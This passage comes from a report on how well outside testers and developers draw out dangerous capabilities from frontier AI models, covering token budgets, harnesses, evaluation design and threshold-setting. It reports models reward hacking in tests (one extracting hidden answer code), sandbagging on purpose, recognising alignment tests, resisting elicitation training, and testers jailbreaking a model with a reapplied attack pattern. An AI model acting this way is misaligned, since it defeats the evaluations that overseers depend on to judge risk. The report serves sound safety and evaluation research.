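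AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizon, the length of task (in hours of expert human work) that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours as of May 2026. But the horizon clearly rose with the larger budget, and no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens.

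A low token cap distorts results most on the hardest tasks. AISI found that a task a person could do in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A model that runs out of tokens on a long task scores zero, just like a model that could never have done it.

But hacking may be an extreme case. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in other fields, all with the same simple harness, and compared results at typical published budgets with results at much larger ones.

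| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
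| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already give models large budgets there. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, and the gain varied widely between models. HealthBench is more relevant to the invented biology evaluation, because both consist of written answers that a grader marks against an expert's rubric. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model can't rerun a failed biology experiment. But Humanity's Last Exam also consists of written questions, and there the larger budget added 12 points. Someone would have to test a larger budget on the biology questions to find out whether it helps there.

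Testing a model with a larger token budget mostly takes money, and less than one might expect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running a suite of 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,550. It is hard to know when to stop raising the budget, because each doubling added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which should fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will fail anyway.

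McFadyen and colleagues achieved their gains without a developer's knowledge. They deliberately used simple, general methods, so an outsider could expect gains at least as large. AISI still caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states plainly that results under this cap understate what the models can do. A government tester can therefore have a good reason to publish a low figure, and anyone who quotes that figure as ruling out a dangerous capability has misread it.

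### Repeated attempts

A model's success rate on single attempts can be accurate but of almost no use to anyone deciding whether to release it. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once. If every task in a suite is like this one and the capability threshold is solving half the tasks, the model would be far below the threshold with one attempt per task and just above it with fourteen. At $10 a run, 50 attempts would cost $500, and an attacker could expect to pay about $200 for each success.

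The arithmetic depends heavily on the attempts being independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only with the mixed third. If a 5% average meant that a model always solved one task in 20 and never solved the others, 50 attempts would leave its score at 5%. An average alone can't distinguish this case from one where the model has a 5% chance on every task, so a reader needs the results for each task.

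Extra attempts also help more when you can tell which one worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a question. In half of each model's runs, they told it whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Even without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any answer was right, which is generous because a real user wouldn't know which answer to trust. Resubmitting also helped on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, but feedback made no significant difference there.

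A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn that a suggested fix was wrong. The developer's engineers have no special insight into either situation, but they know when their product repeats work that users can't see. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Pro separately in some cases because that setting uses extra computing power in parallel, which could change the risk.

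### Refusals and further training

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for a helpful-only model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version that OpenAI called "railfree", which apparently meant it lacked the usual safeguards.

Outsiders who don't have a version of the model without safeguards have to trick the model into answering. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts did this with GPT-5.5 by finding one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. They then used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the pattern at every turn. Few outside teams could do the same, and breaking safeguards takes time away from measuring ability. The developer can spare them this work with almost no effort, provided it trusts them to keep the model secure.

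A developer's private knowledge probably matters most in further training, or fine-tuning. The developer knows what data the model has seen, which training methods worked on it and which ruined it. Unless the model's weights are public, outsiders need the developer's permission to retrain it. The developer can let outsiders submit training data, or it can do the training itself, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss. But it can't easily write down everything its training team has learned.

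Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning gives evaluators a margin of safety if they can retrain a model and attackers can't. If the evaluators still fail to draw out an ability, that is stronger evidence that attackers would fail too. The margin disappears if someone steals the weights.

### Scores that are too high

Stronger elicitation can also produce a misleadingly high score, because a model that works longer with better tools has more chances to cheat. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where the model gained credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

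The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon at 50% reliability was:

- about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure
- about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out
- more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success.

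METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done it honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. In a hacking test, extracting a hidden answer is also some evidence of hacking skill.

METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR therefore needed the developer's evidence to interpret the result, even though it had its own tasks, its own harness and a good deal of access.

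### Who has drawn out more

Outsiders sometimes get more capability out of a model than its developer does. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model hacked about as well as its predecessor, o3, and solved none of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios unaided. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, then ran GPT-5 in its own harness, which has specialised tools and several agents directed by a central coordinator. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that this system passed 79% of an internal benchmark, compared with 55% for XBOW's previous best, a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. With GPT-5, the system also hacked nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

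The title of that article overstates the evidence. De Moor and Ziegler compared different models in one harness, not GPT-5 with and without the harness, and their tasks were not OpenAI's. XBOW also benefits commercially from the finding. Irregular, another outside team, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and concluded in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that the model still fell short of a dependable offensive tool. OpenAI had said that its own results were probably lower bounds.

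The remaining effect is still significant. XBOW had got little out of o3, but it got more out of GPT-5 than out of any earlier model. Its harness showed a large difference between the two models, which OpenAI's tests had rated about equal. XBOW's staff knew a lot about breaking into websites, though they didn't know how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.

The clearest case on the other side comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on a Princeton leaderboard that tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the Princeton team's own harness, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better with a harness using Claude Code. Its score with that harness was 78%, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*.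 *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the team spent three days checking Carlini's results and declared the benchmark solved. Correcting a few grading errors widened the gap between the harnesses further.

These outsiders were capable and knew the benchmark well, yet they missed nearly half of what the model could do. CORE-Bench isn't a dangerous capability evaluation, but a team could make the same mistake in one. Anthropic had to reveal very little to correct the mistake, though, because Claude Code was already a public product. The outsiders needed someone to tell them Claude Code was worth trying, and a few days to try it.

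A developer's own harness doesn't always improve the measured result. In February, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex would beat its own general-purpose harnesses on its software tasks, and repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

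METR suspects that its versions of the developers' harnesses were still slightly unpolished, and that a variant of GPT-5 built for Codex might have done better. Another plausible explanation METR offers for the result is that programmers mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

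The same developer's harness raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on one set of tasks but did not raise it on another. Even with inside knowledge of the model, evaluators could not have safely skipped the comparison. OpenAI's request that evaluators run at least a baseline in Codex is sensible for the same reason, as long as they also try other harnesses. METR already chooses its harness by testing options on a small set of practice tasks.

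### What outsiders still need from the developer

Even a well-funded team needs time to test a model. METR runs each of its tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in all. This should take about a day in theory, but takes at least one to two weeks in practice because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspected cheating. A tester who gets only a few days with a model will have to skip some of this work, however skilled they are.

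Outsiders also need the right version of the model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished a second cyber range, Cooling Tower. Anthropic later supplied a newer version, which AISI reports finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI could not have learned how the newer version performed through better elicitation of the older one.

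A subtler problem is that a model can run in a degraded state, for instance because someone compressed it to save money or misconfigured its input format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outsiders to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. This helps catch outsiders' mistakes, but if the developer failed to draw out its model's full capabilities, a matching score would be falsely reassuring.

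Developers can write down much of the remaining knowledge. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and a guide to setting up Codex. A developer that gave outside evaluators such a guide, a helpful-only version of the final model, several weeks to test it and enough computing credit would lose most of its advantage over them, apart from its skill in further training.

How much the developer's private knowledge matters depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, evaluators need to draw out only the abilities an attacker could. Most attackers also lack the developer's private knowledge, although after release they have months to experiment and can copy methods other people discover. An outside team with a larger budget and better access than the attackers in the threat model could therefore support a fairly strong rule-out claim without knowing everything the developer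 knows. Excluding the people who know most about the model's training is much harder to justify for loss of control, because the model itself might use an ability that no evaluator had managed to draw out.

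## Under-elicitation and whether outsiders can detect it

Most people who rely on a dangerous capability evaluation never test the model themselves. Regulators, customers and other researchers read the developer's report, which gives a score and some account of the testing. If the score understates what the model can do, they need a way to detect that and, preferably, to find out why.

### Three causes of a falsely low score

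Suppose the developer in the invented biology evaluation reports that its model answered 35% of the 200 questions correctly, when better testing would have produced a score of 60%. One explanation is that the team lacked time or skill, so it used the first harness that worked and didn't notice that the search tool kept timing out. Honest mistakes happen even in prominent results. OpenAI corrected the health benchmark scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests.

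Another explanation is that the developer held back on purpose. Its engineers may have known of a better harness and not used it, or its managers may have stopped the testing while the score was still comfortably low. In an extreme case, the developer could train the model to fail questions that look dangerous.

The model itself might also have recognised the test and deliberately got questions wrong, because a high score would have led the developer to retrain it.

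Van der Weij and colleagues, who introduced the term "sandbagging" to this field in 2024, applied it to deliberate underperformance by either developers or models, since either might have a reason to keep a score low. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while performing normally on harmless ones. They also got models to aim for particular scores, and trained Llama 3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A capable model that imitates a weaker one might avoid the suspicion that a score of zero would arouse.

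The causes can overlap. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer might accidentally teach a model to sandbag. The developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or train away open refusals but leave the model with a habit of quietly answering badly.

In a report, all of these cases appear as 35%. A wrong answer caused by a broken search tool can look the same as one the model gave deliberately. OpenAI says that when a monitor sees only a model's actions, it is hard to tell strategic underperformance from a real lack of ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) also describes a circularity in detecting sandbagging, which means scoring below one's true ability. That ability may be unknown, since the evaluation was meant to measure it.

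The danger is the same whatever the cause, because the model could answer 60% of the questions in every case. But the remedy depends on the cause. More time and a better harness would help an honest team, do nothing about a developer that didn't want to use them, and perhaps do little about a model that was choosing to fail.

### What a low score can rule out

A test score gives a lower bound on a model's ability. Ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound, which testers can't infer from the score without an argument about how hard they tried to elicit the capability.

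In the biology evaluation, the threshold is the virologists' average score, 50%. One team uses a plain prompt and a small token budget, and the model answers 70 of the 200 questions correctly, or 35%. Another team gives the same model a better harness, a working search tool and more tokens, all of which the novice in the threat model could get, and it answers 120 correctly, or 60%. Both scores are accurate for the setups used. But if only the first team had tested the model, the developer would have declared it safely below the threshold when it could score 10 points above.

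Reporting a margin of error wouldn't have alerted anyone that the search tool might be broken, because the margin accounts only for luck in the choice of questions. For 70 correct answers out of 200, the usual 95% range is about 28% to 42%, which is still well below 50%.

How much a low score should reassure anyone depends on how often the testing misses an ability the model has. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that the model is above the threshold. Suppose also that weak testing misses the ability in 80% of the models that have it, strong testing misses it in 10%, and neither gives false positives. A low score should then lower the reader's estimate to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9) if the testing was weak, and to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55) if it was strong.

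Nobody knows these miss rates for a real evaluation, so developers have to find other ways to argue that they tried hard enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two arguments. For misuse by people, the testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, is probably more capable than a lone terrorist. Because attackers' methods improve, the developer should repeat the test periodically. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still react. But no team can represent everyone who might modify a model after its weights become public.

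The size of the team matters less if the worry is that the model itself is holding back. Redwood Research thinks that helpful-only training probably removes any general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because it would show up during training. A model that held back only on a few important tests could still do so after that training. The developer would then have to train it on the dangerous task itself, and argue that the model would also have held back during this training and that the training would have corrected it.

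### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

Researchers can measure how much testers miss if they already know what a model can do. They train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then give it to testers who don't have the password. Running the model with the password shows its true ability, which researchers can compare with what the testers recovered.

Early results favoured the testers. Greenblatt and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that further training on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the examples came from a narrow part of the subject. Testers who had no worked examples but could judge the model's answers could often recover it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, but this was less reliable.

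Hofstätter and colleagues then made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), they compared ordinary password-locked models with a new kind, made by disrupting the model's internal processing whenever the password was absent. They tried prompting, steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) and further training. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only further training recovered the new kind's ability. The researchers recommend further training wherever possible.

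So a tester who could only write prompts might have found all of the hidden ability or none of it, depending on the task and on how the researchers had hidden it. Most outside evaluators have roughly the same limitation, because they access the model through an external interface.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran the most realistic contest. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three were honest but had odd habits or an unusual design to confuse the blue team. The blue team, made up of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

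For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing would have done. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like ordinary mistakes.

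The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, and the team changed its verdict on Cedar. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. According to later analysis, the same technique would have raised the score of the other sandbagger, Oak, by 35 points on the hacking test it was failing deliberately.

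The technique was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. It also raised one honest model's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, because training on an example can teach a model something new as well as uncover hidden ability. Oak's password restored only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain can't have been hidden ability. An outsider who saw a score jump after training would know that the first score was too low, but not whether anyone had lowered it on purpose. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train away possible sandbagging before they measure, without waiting to detect it.

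This experiment is unusually relevant to a dishonest developer because, as the researchers acknowledge, the red team trained the underperformance directly into its models, which such a developer could also do. They also warn that ten models (counting five from a practice round) and a single blue team are too few to give a detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main contest came from the same base model, so the results may not carry over to others, and the full abilities of a model that underperforms for its own reasons might be harder to elicit. The technique that worked required permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on. A virologist could write such an answer for a troubleshooting question, but perhaps nobody could write a perfect one for an open-ended research task.

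In 2026, researchers mostly looked for hidden ability inside the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model's components work together when it tries to answer correctly and when it has a reason to fail. In four models, switching off the components whose connections had weakened most recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off random ones. When the models were trying to answer correctly, switching off those components lowered their performance by at most 1.25 points.

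Such methods need access to the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with this access can already recover hidden abilities through ordinary further training. But further training may not always work. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that a model can learn to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit its abilities.

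### Models that recognise the test

In all of those experiments, people deliberately made the models underperform. Apollo Research looks for cases where a model underperforms on its own. It exposes the model to information that a high score could lead the developer to remove one of the model's abilities or cancel its release, then checks whether the score drops.

Sandbagging dropped for GPT-5. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged to keep its abilities so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, that model was the first from OpenAI that Apollo Research had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks. It answered every question correctly on two versions of one test, and scored 99.6% on another where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

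However, in 52% of the runs with that incentive, the model's written reasoning contained moderate or strong signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0% of the runs without the incentive. The model sometimes called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval." A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave honestly for that reason, and might behave differently if it believed the threat was real.

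The two percentages together are more reassuring than the 52% alone. If they describe the same runs, the model failed only 0.4% of them. Even if all the failures were among the 48% of runs without clear signs of recognition, it still answered correctly in about 99% of those. But this argument assumes that a model will write it down when it recognises a test.

That assumption is weaker for newer models. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and conceal it, the model did so much better than its predecessor that OpenAI concluded it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. This is evidence about what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI didn't report that the model sandbags on its own initiative. Apollo had three days with Astra and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did.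 Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weren't substantial evidence either way. The AI Security Institute had a more basic problem, because up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking runs.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming, describes how heavily such experiments can depend on their instructions. In one, researchers told the model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. In another, they gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Obedience explains the first result better than the second, because nobody asked the model to fail in the second experiment, though the researchers did supply both the goal and the threat. For now, a low score is more likely to come from a broken test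 harness than from a scheming model, but outsiders have lost some of their means of telling the two apart.

### What an outsider can check

A reader without access to the model can still learn a lot from a report that thoroughly describes the test's budget and harness. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time and cost, the tools, and which safeguards were on. A reader could then notice that the testers allowed one attempt where an attacker could make fifty. But these details don't reveal whether the prompts were good, or whether the developer tried four setups and accurately described only the one with the weakest result.

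Another useful sign of under-elicitation is a score that was still rising when testing stopped, as GPT-5.5's was on hacking tasks at the highest token limits the AI Security Institute used. A score that has levelled off doesn't rule out under-elicitation. In the biology example, the weak setup might level off at 35% however many tokens the testers allowed, because extra tokens wouldn't fix the search tool. A sandbagging model could also keep its score level at any point below its real ability.

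Refusals can hide an ability if testers count them as wrong answers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%). OpenAI also published the score Astra would get if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as correct, which was 54 (90%). Astra would have reached the threshold if it could have correctly answered at least 10 of the 16 questions it avoided. On another test, about faulty laboratory protocols, the two scores were 41% and 45% against a threshold of 54%, so refusals did not affect whether Astra reached the threshold.

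Publishing both scores is good practice, and any reader can check whether a developer has done so. But the adjustment catches only answers that the grader classifies as refusals. It would miss a model that had learned to give confident wrong answers to dangerous questions. Taylor and colleagues found that training their sandbagging models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden ability.

A reader can also compare the settings used in the safety tests with those the developer uses to sell the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch scores for Astra were the best at any level of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that rerunning tests under different conditions is good for marketing, and that the system card doesn't always explain how OpenAI ran its tests. Safety tests should also report the best result from several settings,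 even though doing so may flatter a product, because an attacker would choose the best setting too. If a developer reports its coding scores at maximum effort and its biology scores at medium effort, it should have to explain why.

This comparison works only where the product and the safety test require similar skills. It would also miss a model that used its full ability on coding but held back on biology, or a developer that failed to elicit its model's full ability on either.

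Scores that don't fit the pattern are worth checking for sandbagging. Redwood Research argues that if a sandbagging model fails only a few kinds of task, the gap stands out, and if it fails many, the developer's engineers will probably train it to stop. This check is hard to apply to small tests. On OpenAI's set of 20 research problems that had each delayed its own staff by at least a day, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of three models, at 5.8%. Each problem is worth five points, so a newer model's lower score is almost no evidence of sandbagging. The check can also miss a sandbagging model. Cedar's scores looked ordinary because it was copying a model that really was weaker.

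The most demanding check is to test the evaluation team itself. An outside body could hide an ability in a copy of the developer's model, or ask the developer to do it under supervision, and see whether the team recovers it. A team that couldn't find a planted ability shouldn't be trusted to rule out a natural one. Success would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the team could undo one kind of hiding when it knew it was being watched. The team might put less effort into the real evaluation, and the same methods might not reveal an ability that the model naturally fails to show. The check would also catch incompetence more easily than dishonesty, since a dishonest team could pass it and then use a weaker method in the real evaluation.

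### Whether any developer has done it on purpose

There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately under-elicited a model on a dangerous capability evaluation. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that it is possible, and the red team in the auditing game acted out how a developer might do it.

The public record does show weak testing. The essay that accused three leading developers of under-elicitation cited poor methods and missing details, which could result from haste. OpenAI said that its results for GPT-5's hacking, which XBOW's tests called into question, were probably lower bounds on the model's ability. A company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to volunteer that.

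Developers also publish results that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability and added strict safeguards. This is evidence against the idea that companies always arrange for their models to pass, though it is weaker evidence about cases where the result is less clear. By then Astra's hacking ability would have been hard to hide, because customers would have discovered it. Counting refusals as correct answers in biology also had little consequence for OpenAI, since it had already treated earlier models as High capability in that area.

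The lack of a proven case of deliberate under-elicitation is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders have rarely had the access they would need to find one, such as internal messages, records of abandoned test runs, or permission to train the model. If a developer ran a stronger test but published the weaker result, its logs would contain the evidence, and an auditor could ask for them. If the developer never ran the stronger test, an auditor might be able to show that the testing was poor, but would probably find no evidence of whether this was intentional.

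## How the choice of test and threshold can favour the developer

By choosing the test, a developer can get more of its models released than a neutral tester would, even if it tests them rigorously and publishes every result truthfully. Economists have worked out how this happens, and it can work even when the audience isn't naive.

### An honest test that serves its author

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation, but chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and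 three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge is still reasoning correctly, because an incriminating result makes guilt exactly as likely as innocence.

Suppose that 30% of new AI models are dangerous, and that neither the developer nor the regulator knows which. The regulator permits a release only if the chance that the model is dangerous, given its test result, is at most 10%. Without a test, the chance is 30%, so the regulator blocks every model. Out of 1,000 models, a perfect test passes exactly the 700 that are safe.

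The developer can release more models if the test misses some of the dangerous ones. It wants every safe model to pass, because it loses a release and gains nothing when one fails. It also wants as many dangerous models to pass as the regulator will tolerate. If the test passes a share x of the dangerous models, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 0.3x ÷ (0.7 + 0.3x). Setting this equal to the regulator's limit of 0.1 gives 0.27x = 0.07, so x is about 0.26. The test therefore passes about 78 of the 300 dangerous models along with the 700 safe ones. About 78% of all models pass, and 10% of those are dangerous. Every model that fails is dangerous, so the developer can truthfully say that the test raises no false alarms.

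The whole benefit of this test goes to the developer. A limit of 10% implies that the regulator considers one dangerous release as bad as nine safe releases are good. By that measure, the 78 dangerous releases cancel out the 700 safe ones, so the regulator is no better off than if it had blocked everything.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuasion helps only someone whose audience would otherwise say no. If the regulator thought that just 5% of models were dangerous, it would permit them all untested, and the developer would have no use for a test that its model could fail. American developers are closer to this position, since they don't need anyone's permission to release a model.

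A developer could pick the more lenient design whenever it had two defensible options. This would give it some of the benefit of a test that misses exactly 26% of dangerous models, even though no developer could build such a test.

### When the regulator can't see how lenient the test is

The example so far assumes that the regulator knows how often the test passes a dangerous model. In practice, the developer is better placed than anyone else to estimate that rate. Suppose the developer reports every score accurately but says that its test passes 26% of dangerous models when it really passes 60%. Then 180 dangerous models are released along with the 700 safe ones, so about 20% of released models are dangerous, which is twice the limit.

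If a regulator suspects this and expects the developer to pass every model, it learns nothing from a pass and goes back to blocking them all, including the 700 safe ones. Secrecy can therefore hurt honest developers too, which gives them a commercial reason to let outsiders check how the test works.

Most real cases fall between full trust and none. Frechette (2017) describes an experiment in which a sender announces how it will report, learns the facts, and then may secretly revise its plan. The receiver knows only the probability that the message came from the announced plan. In the AI example, the developer might announce a perfect test but sometimes be able to secretly turn a fail into a pass. The regulator can trust a pass only if at most 26% of dangerous models get through, so if the developer can overturn more than that share of fails, the regulator should block every model, however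 good the announced test is.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) applies this kind of model to drug approval, where a company pays for trials and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. If trials are free and delay costs nothing, a company that controls the research and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request gets the same result as the prosecutor. The regulator never rejects a good drug but approves too many harmful ones. A regulator that commits to a standard before the research starts makes neither mistake.

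Research costs largely reverse this ranking. A company that pays for the trials will give up on some good drugs too early, especially if the regulator keeps asking for more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does better by leaving the company in control.

An AI developer could use this result to argue for keeping control of its tests, since the public also loses out when a release is late. The argument is stronger for long studies with human volunteers than for automated hacking tests, which are cheap to run. But even in the arrangement that favours the company most, the regulator decides how much risk to accept, whereas AI developers control their tests and mostly set that limit too.

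### The designer's choices

A narrow threat model, chosen before any questions are written, can make an AI model look safe. In the invented biology evaluation, the team worried about a novice who gets stuck on failed experiments. If the AI model is more dangerous in the hands of a trained biologist designing something new, 200 excellent troubleshooting questions will not detect that danger. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that people overlook.

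Stelling and colleagues found that nine of twelve developers made no commitment to search for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10% on this point. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explicitly excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature. Cohere may be right about the research, but it is treating the lack of a good test as a reason not to test for these risks.

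Test tasks can also be a poor measure of the harm a model could enable. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's score on a standard set of security questions predicts its score on similar questions, but the tasks in a real attack don't come from that set. Suppose half of the questions in a biology test require the model to read a photograph of a laboratory result, which it does badly. It scores 20% on those and 60% on the rest, for 40% overall, which is low enough to pass. But if a novice described the photographs in words, the model might answer those questions as well as it answers the rest.

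If a developer defines a threshold with a vague word like "significant", whoever interprets that word sets the threshold after seeing the score. Leicht notes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that people read the same result in opposite ways. Those who already worry about an ability take the test as proof that the model has it, while sceptics reply that the testers prompted the model to show it. This makes it hard to agree on a threshold in advance.

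The rule for what counts as crossing matters even when the threshold is a number. In the biology evaluation, the threshold is 50% on 200 questions. A model that scores 55% has a 95% range of about 48% to 62%. If crossing requires a score clearly above 50%, this model hasn't crossed. If the developer must instead show that the score is clearly below 50%, the model has to score about 43% or less to count as below the threshold. For any score between about 43% and 57%, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

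For some developers, whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on what other companies have released. Stelling and colleagues quote Meta's rule that a model crosses its threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model as dangerous as a competitor's would not cross it. If every company used this rule, each dangerous release would make the next one easier to justify.

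Finally, a developer can revise the threshold after seeing the results, much as drug companies have sometimes switched the outcome they use to judge a trial. Such revisions are easier to investigate than the other choices because developers publish their safety frameworks and people keep the old versions.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has the most detailed public record of changes to its policy. It posts every version and explains the main changes, which may make it seem to change its policy more often than companies that explain less. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the successive versions show that some changes made the policy stricter and others made it looser.

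| Date | Change | Effect on the developer | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | The ability, at the level first chosen, doesn't require those safeguards |
| October 2024 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Stricter | Rapid progress could outpace efforts to assess risk |
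| October 2024 | A general argument that the model is far from the threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Mixed | The most accurate tests change often |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need more than the safeguards then planned |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Looser | Dangerous abilities don't come grouped in levels |
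| February 2026 | AI research threshold moves from automating an entry-level researcher to doubling the pace of progress | Looser | Part of a complete rewrite |
| May 2026 | New definition of help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Mixed | To capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself |

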